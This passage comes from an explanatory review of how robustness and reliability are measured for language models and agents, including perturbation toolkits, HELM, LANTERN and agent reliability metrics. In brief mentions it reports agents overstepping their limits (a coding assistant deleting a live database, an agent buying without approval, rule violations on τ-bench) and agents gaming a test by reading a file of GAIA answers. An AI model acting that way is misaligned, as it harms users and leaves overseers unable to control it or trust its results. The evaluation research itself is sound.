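| Character | Look-alike letters | I watch a ŝmârt, sweet and playful romaňtîĉ comedy. | 98% | 86% |
| Character | Sound-alike spelling | I wotch a smart, sweet and playful romentic comedy. | 100% | 100% |
| Word | Synonyms | I watch a smart, sweet and naughty romantic comedy. | 32% | 14% |
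| Word | Words that fit the context | We watch a smart, sweet and playful romantic teleplay. | 44% | 20% |
| Word | Inflection | I watched a smart, sweet and playful romantic comedies. | 100% | 98% |
| Sentence | Syntax | In my eyes will be a witty, sweet romantic comedy. | 28% | 2% |
| Sentence | Distraction | I watch a smart, sweet and playful romantic comedy. True is not False. | 94% | 82% |

Even these showcase examples stray from the original texts, since "naughty" is a poor synonym for "playful" in a film review and the syntax example is barely English. Each percentage comes from 50 texts, all of which had fooled a model. The percentages are probably lower than they would be for altered texts in general, because a text whose correct label has changed is more likely to appear to fool a model.

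Chen and colleagues measure the degree of change in three ways. For an attacker's character changes, it is the number of edited characters \(n_c\) divided by the length of the text \(N_c\). For word changes, and for the slips of ordinary users, it is the number of altered words \(n_w\) divided by the total \(N_w\). For changes to whole sentences, a program turns the original and the altered version into lists of numbers, \(\mathbf{x}\) and \(\mathbf{x}'\), and compares their directions:

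\[
D_c = \frac{n_c}{N_c}, \qquad D_w = \frac{n_w}{N_w}, \qquad D_s = 1 - \cos(\mathbf{x}, \mathbf{x}').
\]

In the typing-error example, turning "sweet" into "swet" takes one edit and turning "and" into "adn" takes two. That makes three edits in 51 characters, so \(D_c\) is about 0.06. Two of the nine words changed, so \(D_w\) is 0.22. A degree of 0.1 therefore means something different for each measure, and two changes with equal degrees may not be equally severe.

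At each degree, the toolkit makes at least 100 altered versions of every item and computes two scores. If \(x'_{ij}\) is version \(j\) of item \(i\), with \(M\) versions of each of \(N\) items, the average-case and worst-case scores are

\[
A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathbb{1}[f(x'_{ij}) = y_i], \qquad
W = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\prod_{j=1}^{M}\mathbb{1}[f(x'_{ij}) = y_i].
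\]

A model that gets 99 of 100 altered versions of every item right has an average-case score of 99% but a worst-case score of 0%, because one wrong version fails the whole item. The versions can come from fixed rules, or from a search that hides each word in turn to find which ones most affect the model's confidence. In tests of two sizes of RoBERTa, the search lowered average-case scores more than fixed rules did, but fixed rules lowered worst-case scores more, probably because the search altered only the important words and so tried fewer possibilities. Heavy changes pushed most worst-case scores close to zero, which makes those scores useless for comparing models.

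### Handling invalid texts

Earlier toolkits tried to remove invalid texts with a single threshold, such as a minimum similarity to the original. Chen and colleagues object that such a filter throws out harmless misspellings because they look odd. They keep every text but give heavy changes less weight. If \(\theta_1, \dots, \theta_n\) are the scores from the heaviest change to the lightest, then

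\[
V_1 = \theta_1, \qquad V_t = \beta V_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,\theta_t \quad (t = 2, \dots, n),
\]

and \(V_n\) is the final score for the dimension. Chen and colleagues set \(\beta\) to 0.5, so with five degrees of change the lightest counts for 50%, the next for 25%, and the heaviest two for about 6% each. They advise a smaller \(\beta\) for high-stakes uses, to put more emphasis on heavily altered texts, but in their formula a smaller \(\beta\) does the opposite. At 0.2, the lightest change alone makes up 80% of the score.

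Degree of change matched the raters' judgements better than grammar checks, sentence similarity or a language model's estimate of how natural the text was. But it suits some dimensions much better than others. It works well for typing errors, because nearly all the light changes were valid and nearly all the heavy ones were not. Sound-alike spellings stayed valid at every degree, so the weighting discounts them needlessly. Raters rejected more than half of the synonym swaps even at the lightest degree, 0.05, and no choice of \(\beta\) can correct for that. Chen and colleagues suggest using the human ratings themselves as weights in future.

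### From test sentences to prompts

Today's general-purpose models receive test questions inside a prompt, which may also contain instructions, worked examples and a list of possible answers. A tester can change any of these. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied only the layout of the prompt template, such as its spacing, capital letters and separators. The accuracy of Llama-2-13B, a 2023 Meta model, differed by as much as 76 points between layouts.

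In *LANTERN*, Kodavali and Singh (2026) tested changes to three parts of the prompt: the spelling of the question, the answer choices and the instructions. They used twelve open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, all from 2023 or 2024, so their results don't cover the leading models of 2026. For the spelling tests, a program put a typing error, a doubled letter or a missing letter into 10%, 30% or 50% of the words in each question. For the answer choices, it replaced one option with a stock phrase. The table gives the average MMLU scores of the twelve models, along with the scores of the models that did worst and best on the unaltered test.

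| MMLU accuracy (%) | Twelve-model average | Llama-3.2-1B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original questions | 59.4 | 46.0 | 76.9 |
| Doubled letter in half the words | 56.7 | 42.8 | 74.5 |
| Missing letter in half the words | 54.1 | 41.5 | 70.5 |
| Typing error in half the words | 53.3 | 40.5 | 70.1 |
| A wrong option becomes "None of these" | 62.1 | 48.7 | 78.2 |
| A wrong option becomes "All of the above" | 45.8 | 5.9 | 74.7 |
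| An option becomes "Both A and B" or similar | 38.2 | 14.8 | 71.3 |
| The correct option becomes "None of these" | 17.3 | 10.9 | 33.8 |

Errors in half the words, far more than most people make, lowered accuracy by only 3 to 6 points on average. Typing errors in 10% of the words lowered it by an average of 1.6 points. Models with similar accuracy on the original questions could lose different amounts. Phi-3.5-mini and the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B scored 68.7% and 68.0% on the original questions, but 58.1% and 60.9% with typing errors in half the words.

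Changes to the answer choices mattered much more. The option "All of the above" hardly affected Phi-4 but cut Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy from 46% to 6%. When "None of these" replaced the correct option, and so became the right answer, every model lost more than 28 points and average accuracy fell below the 25% expected from guessing. That test is also harder in itself, because a model has to rule out all the other options instead of recognising the right one.

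MuSR, a set of reasoning questions about short stories, gave the opposite result. Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy rose from 34% to 67% when "None of these" was correct, and fell to 14% when it was wrong. The model apparently chose that option most of the time, whatever the question. Kodavali and Singh found this bias where questions had only two or three options. A tester who ran only one of the two versions would have mistaken the bias for skill or fragility, depending on the version.

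Some of the apparent robustness in LANTERN is also doubtful. Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, scored 7% on the original questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder test with up to ten options, and 22% once the questions contained typing errors. The original run was probably faulty, because 7% is less than guessing would give and typing errors should not triple a model's score. Kodavali and Singh nevertheless describe Gemma-2-2B as one of the most robust models on that test. They found no clear effect of misspelling on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, but most of the models scored between 24% and 34% to begin with, so they had little accuracy to lose.

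For instruction following, the program altered the constraints in IFEval, a benchmark of requests that can be checked automatically. For example, "do not use commas" might become "do not use semicolons". These edits change the meaning of the request, because a response that met the old constraint may break the new one. Performance fell by 2.85% on average and by about 4% for the Llama models. When asked for four names for God instead of two, Llama-3.1-8B kept repeating "Yahweh". Kodavali and Singh acknowledge that this part of the study used few samples.

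### Is swapping words a test of language?

In *The King is Naked*, La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021) argue that researchers took the idea of robustness from image recognition without asking whether it suits language. An image classifier \(f\) is robust around a picture \(x\) if \(f(x') = f(x)\) for every \(x'\) within a small distance \(\varepsilon\) of \(x\). To apply this to text, researchers represent each word as a point in space, with words that occur in similar contexts close together, and require the model to give the same answer throughout a small region around each word.

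La Malfa and Kwiatkowska see three problems with this:

- Most of the points in such a region don't correspond to any word, so a model can fail the test on an input that nobody could ever type.
- Replacing one word at a time can turn "the movie was good" into "the film was nice", but not into "an enjoyable thriller". Passing the test therefore says little about ordinary paraphrases.
- "Good" and "bad" occur in similar contexts and often lie close together. A model that has to treat neighbours alike may learn to ignore the difference that matters most in a film review.

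In place of this they propose semantic robustness. A linguistic rule \(R\), such as negation, turns a text \(s\) into a set of new texts that still make sense for the task, each with its own correct answer. From "the movie was good", negation might produce "a bad film" or "it is false that the movie is good". If \(p\) is the model's performance on the original and \(p'\) its performance on a new text, the model is semantically robust to the rule, with tolerance \(\tau\), when

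\[
\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim R(s)}[p'] \ge p - \tau.
\]

The model therefore has to stay correct, even if that means changing its answer. For a whole task, \(p\) is accuracy on the ordinary test set and \(p'\) is accuracy on texts that contain the phenomenon. If a classifier is right on 90% of ordinary reviews and 79% of negated ones, its accuracy drops by 11 points, so it passes with a tolerance of 15 points and fails with a tolerance of 5.

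La Malfa and Kwiatkowska used sentence templates to test negation, mixed sentiment and sarcasm. Small networks that were about 90% accurate on ordinary film reviews got only 40% to 48% of the negated sentences right, where guessing would give 50%. They also tested networks that other researchers' methods had made robust to word swaps. On mixed sentiment, this training lowered the accuracy of one kind of network from 47% to 29%. On negation, it raised another kind from 38% to 50%, which is no better than guessing. BERT did much better, with 79% on negation, 70% on mixed sentiment and about 85% on sarcasm, apparently because it was pretrained on far more text. These models are all small or old, but the experiment shows that resistance to word swaps need not bring resistance to other changes.

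### How far the toolkits meet the objection

The larger toolkits already went beyond word swaps. TextFlint can reverse an opinion or express it through a double negative, and Robustness Gym can select texts that contain a negation. Both are close to what La Malfa and Kwiatkowska mean by a linguistic rule. The objection applies more to the eight dimensions of Chen and colleagues, because six of them change only characters or single words. LANTERN leaves out synonyms and other changes of wording.

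The main obstacle to going further is automating the changes. A program can misspell a word without affecting the answer, but when Chen and colleagues used a program to rearrange whole sentences, raters accepted only 28% of the results, even after a light change. For sarcasm, Goel and colleagues suggest that people pick out the texts by hand. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska's definition assumes an ideal judge who always knows the correct answer, but in practice they too use templates with labels fixed in advance, including some for sarcasm.

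Such templates also cover a small part of language. When La Malfa and Kwiatkowska tested BERT on templates, it was more accurate on sarcasm (about 85%) than on negation (79%). The order reversed on examples that other researchers had gathered from existing datasets, where its accuracy was 71% on sarcasm and 86% on negation.

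## Dividing robustness by what a deployed system must do

Testers can also choose aspects of robustness by listing what the people who depend on a working system need besides correct answers, rather than by using categories of their own, such as abilities and kinds of change. For example, an airline that lets a program handle bookings needs it to cope with badly typed requests, treat identical requests alike, keep working when the flight database is slow, and pass cases it is likely to get wrong to a person. Robustness is then one requirement among several, and its aspects are the conditions that the system will meet in use.

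### HELM's seven measures

Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, took this approach in a benchmark called HELM. To find out what makes a system useful, they listed more than thirty qualities from the topics on which AI conferences invite papers. Researchers' interests are only a stand-in for users' needs, and Liang and colleagues suggest asking a wider group in future.

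They kept the qualities that a tester can measure by sending a model text and reading the output, without knowing how developers built the model or where people will use it. That left accuracy, calibration (agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right), robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. They dropped reliability, security and maintainability because measuring them requires knowledge of the wider system.

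Earlier benchmarks mostly reported accuracy and left other qualities to separate datasets. Liang and colleagues measured all seven qualities on the same 16 tasks where they could, so that a developer could see whether gains in one came with losses in another. They measured 98 of the 112 combinations of task and quality. Most of the other 14 made no sense, such as measuring toxicity when a model only picks from listed answers. They tested 30 models, all of which are now obsolete.

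To measure robustness, a program made several mild changes to each test item, such as common misspellings and different capitalization, and the worst result was the item's score. This works like Chen and colleagues' worst-case score, except that items with free-form answers can earn partial credit.

Liang and colleagues also tested sensitivity with contrast sets on two tasks, yes/no questions and film reviews. They left out adversarial attacks, which need too many queries to each model, and distribution shifts, which a tester can't identify without knowing the training data.

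Accuracy and robustness were very strongly correlated across models on every task. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 came first on both. Liang and colleagues attribute the correlation partly to their choice of measure. A worst-case score is a share of right answers, so a model that gets few of the original questions right can't score well on altered ones. By contrast, more accurate models were better calibrated on one set of common-sense questions but worse calibrated on a similar set.

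Although accuracy and robustness were strongly correlated, a model could still score much lower on robustness than on accuracy. TNLG v2, a model from Microsoft and Nvidia, was the third most accurate at answering questions about stories, with 72.6%, but its worst-case score was 38.9%. On film reviews, GPT-NeoX's score fell only from 94.8% to 91.2%, but the leading models were so close together that it went from second place for accuracy to outside the top ten for robustness.

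OPT-175B, a Meta model, had one of the largest drops, on the task of deciding whether online comments are toxic. Its score fell from 51.3% to 8.8% on comments that mention Black people, and from 50.8% to 24.3% on comments that mention White people. With two possible labels, the original accuracy was no better than chance. But a model that always gave the same label would have stayed near 50%, while one that guessed separately on each of three versions of a comment would get all three right only 12.5% of the time. The low scores therefore mean that OPT's labels changed after trivial edits, and more often on comments about Black people, even though its original accuracy on the two groups was almost identical.

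Models appeared less robust on the contrast sets than under mild changes. The accuracy of GLM-130B, the most accurate model on film reviews, fell by 1.7 points after misspellings and similar changes, but from 95.6% to 86.9% on reviews that experts had edited to reverse the opinion. Liang and colleagues conclude that tests with automated changes may understate how fragile a model is.

### Four requirements from safety engineering

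HELM tested models that answer one prompt at a time. An agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a search engine or a booking database. Its mistakes can therefore do damage directly. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a live database against its instructions, and an OpenAI agent that bought something without the user's approval. A success rate doesn't distinguish such failures from harmless ones. Two file-management agents might each complete 80% of their tasks, even if one sometimes misnames a folder and the other sometimes deletes a shared document.

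Rabanser and colleagues looked at how industries such as aviation, nuclear power and car making judge whether a system is fit for use. Four requirements recurred:

- **Consistency** means behaving the same way under the same conditions. Flight-critical software, for instance, has to respond identically every time.
- **Robustness** means that performance declines gradually when conditions get worse. US aviation rules require tests of sensors in extreme temperatures, turbulence and vibration.
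- **Predictability** means that operators can tell when the system is likely to fail. Nuclear regulators model thousands of possible failures.
- **Safety** means that failures do limited damage. Aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

Rabanser and colleagues treat robustness as one of four dimensions of reliability, so the term has a narrow meaning. If an agent gets a different result when someone reruns the same task, they count that as a failure of consistency rather than robustness, because nothing about the task has changed.

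The main argument for borrowing the list is that engineers in several industries arrived at it independently, after decades of accidents and regulation, and nobody designed it to make language models look good or bad. In *New Paper*, an essay about the work, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan add that they settled on their metrics before running any experiments, so that their expectation of slow progress would not influence the choice.

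However, Rabanser and colleagues borrow only partly from engineering, where reliability is the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. They accept that nobody can yet calculate this probability for agents, because researchers have not agreed on what counts as a failure, which requests an agent will receive, or what conditions it will work in. They offer their metrics as a provisional substitute.

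### How the tests worked

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA consists of questions that most people can answer but that take several steps, such as browsing the web, reading a file and doing a calculation. The study used 165 of them. In τ-bench, a simulated airline customer asks for something like a refund or a new booking, and the agent succeeds only if the airline's database ends up in the right state. The study used 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest, and a faulty answer key can make a reliable agent look unreliable.

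| Test | What Rabanser and colleagues did |
|---|---|
| Repeated runs | Ran each task five times without changing it |
| Prompt changes | Had GPT-4o write five casual versions of each request, with abbreviations, sentence fragments and typing errors |
| Faults | Gave each use of a tool a 0.2 probability of a fault, such as a timeout or a server error |
| Environment changes | Renamed data fields and changed the format of dates, times and responses |
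| Confidence | Asked the agent after each task how sure it was of its result, from 0 to 100 |
| Safety | Had GPT-4o read the record of each run and look for broken rules |

The repeated runs used a temperature of zero. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words, so the remaining variation should come from sources such as tiny rounding differences on a busy server. Users can't change the temperature of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The answers of these models therefore also vary because of random word choice, which puts the models at a disadvantage in comparisons of consistency.

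Rabanser and colleagues used these tests to calculate twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* gives current scores for 15 agents, whose accuracy ranges from 17% to 80%. The table shows the lowest, middle and highest score on each metric.

| Dimension | Metric | A score of 1 means that | Lowest | Middle | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | All runs of a task succeed or all fail | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
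| | Mix of actions | Every run uses the same kinds of action equally often | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| | Order of actions | Every run takes the same actions in the same order | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| | Resources | Every run costs the same | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Robustness | Fault | Faults don't lower accuracy | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | Environment | New formats don't lower accuracy | 0.82 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
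| | Prompt | New wording doesn't lower accuracy | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Predictability | Calibration | Confidence matches the success rate | 0.36 | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| | Discrimination | The agent is surer of every success than of any failure | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| | Brier score | The agent is certain of every success and expects every failure | 0.43 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Safety | Compliance | The agent breaks no rules | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
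| | Harm severity | Broken rules do no harm | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.88 |

The newest models in the tracker are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, all from April or May 2026. Princeton has not yet evaluated Claude Opus 4.8, and the tracker has no results for models the three companies have released since.

### Consistency and a corrected formula

Outcome consistency shows how steadily an agent succeeds or fails at the same task. If \(\hat p_t\) is the share of successful runs on task \(t\), and there are \(T\) tasks, then

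\[
C_{\text{out}} = 1 - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\hat p_t\,(1-\hat p_t)}{0.25}.
\]

The numerator is the variance of the runs, which reaches its maximum of 0.25 when half of them succeed. Suppose two agents both have an accuracy of 60%. The first always solves the same 60% of tasks and always fails the rest, so every \(\hat p_t\) is 1 or 0 and the agent scores 1. The second solves every task in three runs out of five, so every \(\hat p_t\) is 0.6 and it scores 1 − (0.6 × 0.4)/0.25 = 0.04. A business could use the first agent by giving it only the tasks it can do, but would have to check every result from the second.

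The paper's preprint had a faulty version of this formula. It divided the sample variance of the runs by the largest variance possible at that success rate and subtracted the result from 1. But sample variance, which estimates the variance of a wider population, is \(K/(K-1)\) times the variance of the \(K\) observed runs. With five runs, every task with mixed results therefore scored 1 − 1.25 = −0.25, which the formula raised to 0. The corrected version uses the variance of the observed runs and always divides it by 0.25.

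| Successful runs out of five | Preprint score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 or 4 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 2 or 3 | 0 | 0.04 |

The preprint's score was therefore the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed. An agent that solved a task four times out of five got no more credit than one that solved it three times. Four readers pointed out the mistake. In their essay on the preprint, Rabanser and colleagues reported outcome consistency scores of 30% to 75%, while the tracker's current scores range from 55% to 87%. The correction can only have raised scores, but the list of models and the software around them have also changed.

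Five runs also make an erratic agent look somewhat steadier than it is. If an agent has a 60% chance of success on every attempt, it will solve some tasks five times out of five and others only once or twice. Its expected score is

\[
1 - \frac{p(1-p)}{0.25}\left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right) = 1 - 0.96 \times 0.8 \approx 0.23,
\]

and even a pure coin-tosser would average 0.2. The tracker's middle score of 0.70 is well above that, but many tasks must still have had mixed results.

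The other consistency metrics compare how an agent went about the task. For each pair of runs \(i\) and \(j\), the program calculates the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is 0 if both runs used the same mix of actions and 1 if they had no action in common. It also counts how many insertions, deletions and replacements would turn one sequence of actions into the other, and divides by the length of the longer sequence to get \(\hat d\). Averaging over all pairs and tasks gives

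\[
C^{d}_{\text{traj}} = 1 - \overline{\mathrm{JSD}}, \qquad C^{s}_{\text{traj}} = 1 - \overline{\hat d}.
\]

If one run consists of "search, open, calculate" and another of "open, search, calculate", the mix is identical and scores 1. Two replacements are needed to match the order, so the order scores 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33. For resources, the program divides the standard deviation of each cost, such as time or money, by its mean to get the coefficient of variation (CV), and then takes

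\[
C_{\text{res}} = \exp\!\big(-\overline{\mathrm{CV}}\big).
\]

Costs that typically vary by half their mean would give a score of 0.61.

Agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run but varied the order, which makes their work harder to audit. Small models were often as consistent as large ones or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a problem in more ways and so vary more between runs. Failing every time also counts as consistent, which raises the scores of weak models. The least accurate agent in the tracker, at 17%, has an outcome consistency of 0.80.

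### Robustness to faults, formats and wording

All three robustness metrics are versions of the robustness ratio, capped at 1:

\[
R = \min\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{changed}}}{\mathrm{Acc}_{0}},\, 1\right).
\]

Here \(\mathrm{Acc}_0\) is accuracy under normal conditions and \(\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{changed}}\) is accuracy with faults, new formats or new wording. An agent that solves 80% of tasks normally and 68% after rewording scores 0.85. An agent that solves 20% both times scores 1, so a high score means only that the agent keeps most of its normal accuracy. The cap at 1 biases scores slightly downward, because chance can lower an unaffected agent's score but can't raise it above 1.

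Most agents score near the ceiling on fault and environment robustness. In the tracker, 12 of the 15 agents score at least 0.95 on faults and nine do on environment changes, but only two do on prompt changes. The lowest scores are similar on all three, so some agents still have trouble with faults and environment changes. Among the six agents with the highest overall reliability, fault and environment scores range from 0.94 to 1.00, while prompt scores range from 0.84 to 0.95. Prompt robustness is therefore the only one of the three that clearly distinguishes among the better agents.

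Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents cope with technical failures but not with a change of wording. The fault test was mild, however. According to their pseudocode, once the program has triggered a fault, it retries the call up to three times, with success probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The probability that a fault actually reaches the agent is then

\[
0.2 \times 0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.021,
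\]

or about one call in 48. In a task with 20 calls, the agent would have about a 65% chance of meeting no lasting fault at all. A score near 1 on this test says little about how an agent would handle a long outage.

The environment test was also limited. On τ-bench, it made small changes of format, such as turning a departure time of "14:00:00" into "2:00 PM" or a status of "confirmed" into "CONFIRMED". Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that they left out larger changes that agents meet in practice, such as a move to a new database or a new version of a tool. On GAIA, the test also altered the question, by changing capital letters or adding "Please" and "Thank you", so it overlaps with the prompt test.

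They also found that fault and environment scores barely depended on how hard the GAIA questions were, and they suggest that robustness may come from a model's design or training rather than its reasoning ability. But the scores were so close to the maximum that they had little room to vary.

After rewording, most of the leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues think this is because a booking agent has only a few possible actions, so it often takes the same action even when it slightly misreads the request. On the open web, the same misreading can lead an agent to run a different search, and each later step builds on the mistake.

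It is less clear which kind of wording causes the trouble, because the casual versions mix typing errors, abbreviations and new sentence structures. Toolkits such as TextFlint test each of these separately. Some casual versions also change the difficulty of the task. One GAIA-style example asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A casual version says that the tower is in France and asks for the population of Paris, so the agent only has to do the last step.

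### Confidence and harm

Calibration is the first of the three predictability metrics. The program sorts tasks into \(B\) groups by the agent's stated confidence. If group \(b\) has \(n_b\) of the \(N\) tasks, an average confidence of \(\bar c_b\) and a success rate of \(\bar y_b\), then

\[
P_{\text{cal}} = 1 - \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \bar y_b - \bar c_b \rvert .
\]

An agent that is always 70% confident and succeeds 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated. But its confidence is useless for deciding which results to check. The discrimination metric, \(P_{\text{AUROC}}\), captures this by taking every pair of one solved and one failed task and counting how often the agent was more confident about the solved one. Random confidence values would give 0.5. The Brier score combines both qualities, using the confidence \(c_i\) and the outcome \(y_i\) (1 for success, 0 for failure):

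\[
P_{\text{brier}} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (c_i - y_i)^2 .
\]

Recent models, especially Anthropic's, are better calibrated than older ones, meaning that their confidence more closely matches how often they succeed. Discrimination, which is how well confidence separates the tasks a model completes from the ones it fails, has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models do worse than their predecessors.

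The Brier score depends more on accuracy than the other metrics do, because an agent that always claims to be certain gets a score equal to its accuracy. The most accurate agent in the tracker solves 80% of tasks and has a Brier score of 0.81, but its discrimination is only 0.54, so its apparent predictability comes almost entirely from its accuracy.

For safety, compliance is the share of tasks on which the agent broke no rule. Harm severity covers only the tasks with a violation. The worst violation in each one gets a weight \(w_i\) of 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium or 1 for high severity, and

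\[
S_{\text{harm}} = 1 - \text{average of } w_i .
\]

On τ-bench, the rules forbid making unauthorized changes, charging or refunding the wrong amount, skipping identity checks and giving in to customers who push for exceptions. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations for every model. The newest models broke far fewer rules than older ones. Rabanser and colleagues describe the severity scores as generally high, but ten of the 15 agents in the tracker score 0.50 or less, which means their violations were at least medium in severity on average. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average would hide a rare disaster.

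### Uneven progress and the limits of the evidence

Over two years of model releases, Rabanser and colleagues found large gains in accuracy but only small ones in their combined reliability score. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable. Calibration and rule-following have improved a good deal while consistency has hardly changed, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would not know which of these to work on. The argument for measuring them separately would be weaker if agents were almost perfect, but Rabanser and colleagues point out that they are still far from it.

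Princeton found that agents taking the GAIA test had access to a file containing the correct answers, and that some went straight to websites with copies of the test. The team has since closed off the file and blocked the common copies. An agent that looks up the answer will succeed however someone words the question, so the leak may have raised robustness scores as well as accuracy.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do. They also used only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its steps, for each benchmark. A different scaffold might give the same model quite different scores. Setting the temperature to zero may have made agents look more reliable than they are in practice, since developers often need a higher temperature for the best accuracy. The safety scores depend on a language model's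 judgement, which may be unreliable.

A list based on users' needs also has to change with the user. Consistency is essential in a program that processes refunds, but a brainstorming tool that always produced the same ideas would be useless. Reliability matters less when a person reviews the output. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be a good programming assistant but unfit to run a customer-service desk alone. Rabanser and colleagues therefore advise each organisation to choose and weight the metrics for its own purpose.

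### Adding recovery and oversight

The four dimensions leave out what happens after a failure. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, propose two more for systems that act on the outside world or keep a memory. Recoverability is how well people can detect, stop, reverse or contain a failure. A tester could measure it by the average time to notice and repair a problem, and by how often attempts to undo it succeed. Governability is how well people can audit and restrict the system's decisions over time, including tracing the sources of its information and deleting that information when required. If a booking agent cancels the wrong flight, recoverability covers how soon the airline notices and whether it can restore the seat, while governability covers whether the records show why the agent cancelled and whether a separate check could have blocked it.

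Pan and colleagues also define success more strictly. They count it as a failure when an agent reaches the right answer through unsound reasoning, and as a success when it recognises a gap in its reasoning and refers the case to a person. They look for failures in the whole system as well as in the model. For example, a maintenance assistant might retrieve an outdated procedure, the language model might present it as current, and a technician might follow it, even though no single part had obviously malfunctioned.

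They argue that any claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the conditions the claim covers, and evidence gathered under those conditions. If someone changes the model, the prompt or a tool, the old evidence may no longer apply. The evidence should also include how much the system was used. In their analysis of self-driving cars tested on Californian roads from 2017 to 2019, the ranking of manufacturers by total exits from autonomous mode differed from the ranking by exits per mile.

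Robustness tests for agents usually lack data on how often the tested conditions occur in deployment. Rabanser and colleagues chose the fault probability of 0.2, and nobody has shown that tools fail that often in real use. Suppose an agent solves 80% of ordinary requests and 68% of casually worded ones. If 30% of its users write casually, it will solve 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 68%, or 76.4%, of all requests. If only 5% do, it will solve 79.4%. The robustness ratio is 0.85 in both cases, but casual wording lowers the overall success rate by 3.6 percentage points in the first and 0.6 in the second.

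Pan and colleagues did not measure recoverability or governability on any agent, so nobody knows yet how much the two would add to the four existing dimensions. Recoverability partly overlaps with fault robustness, since an agent that retries after a timeout has recovered from a small failure. Recoverability depends on the database and the staff as much as on the model. Rabanser and colleagues left out uptime and ease of repair because they wanted to evaluate the model and its scaffold rather than the infrastructure around them.

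## The view that robustness follows from competence at the task

All three ways of dividing robustness assume that a model can be good at a task and still be fragile. Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, dispute this for changes that don't affect the correct answer. They argue that once a model has mastered a task, the wording of the question no longer matters. If they are right, researchers could spend less effort measuring robustness separately.

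Proponents of this view argue that researchers mostly study robustness on difficult benchmarks, where a model may only slightly favour one answer and a small change of wording can switch it to another. Similarly, someone guessing at the capital of Kyrgyzstan might be swayed by the phrasing of the question, while someone who knows the capital of France will name it however you ask. A model whose answers change with the wording of graduate-level physics questions may therefore just be weak at physics, and its answers may be perfectly steady on film reviews. Proponents expect that as models master more tasks, they will become robust on those tasks without anyone working on robustness.

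### 24 versions of each question

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues took 100 items from each of six datasets and gave them to nine open-weight models, meaning models whose parameters anyone can download. Each item came in 24 versions, which combined every setting in this table:

| What varied | Settings |
|---|---|
| Prompt template | The original, or a paraphrase by a language model |
| Worked examples in the prompt | Two or four |
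| Noise | None, spaces replaced by another character such as a tab, or random characters at the beginning and end |
| Temperature | 0.2 or 0.6 |

That makes 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 24 versions and 129,600 answers. The paraphrase changed the template for a whole dataset, so the questions apparently kept their published wording. This is a milder test than rewording every question, which Lunardi and colleagues did. However, the temperature was above zero, so some answers would have differed even with the same prompt.

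A model's accuracy is its average over all the versions. Its robustness is its output consistency, the share of items on which it gives the same answer every time. If \(f(x_i^v)\) is the answer to version \(v\) of item \(i\), and \(V\) is the set of 24 versions, then

\[
\mathrm{OC}(f) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[f(x_i^{v}) = f(x_i^{w}) \ \text{for all } v, w \in V\big].
\]

This formula doesn't use the correct answer, so a model that picks the same wrong option all 24 times is consistent on that item, while one that is right 23 times out of 24 is not. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues chose the measure to keep robustness and accuracy as independent as possible. Output consistency overlaps less with accuracy than HELM's worst-case score does, but some overlap remains because a model that gets all 24 versions right must have given the same answer each time.

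### Accuracy and consistency rise together

The datasets ranged from very easy to hard for these models:

| Dataset | Task | Lowest accuracy | Average | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Judging film reviews | 95% | 97% | 97% |
| BoolQ | Yes/no questions about a passage | 88% | 92% | 94% |
| MMLU | School and professional subjects | 70% | 76% | 84% |
| RewardBench | Choosing the better of two responses | 67% | 73% | 78% |
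| MMLU-Pro | Harder questions in the style of MMLU | 50% | 61% | 80% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 34% | 45% | 68% |

Nine models and six datasets give 54 pairs of accuracy and consistency scores. A straight line through them explains 92.4% of the variance in consistency, and its slope is 1.05, so each extra point of accuracy goes with about one extra point of consistency.

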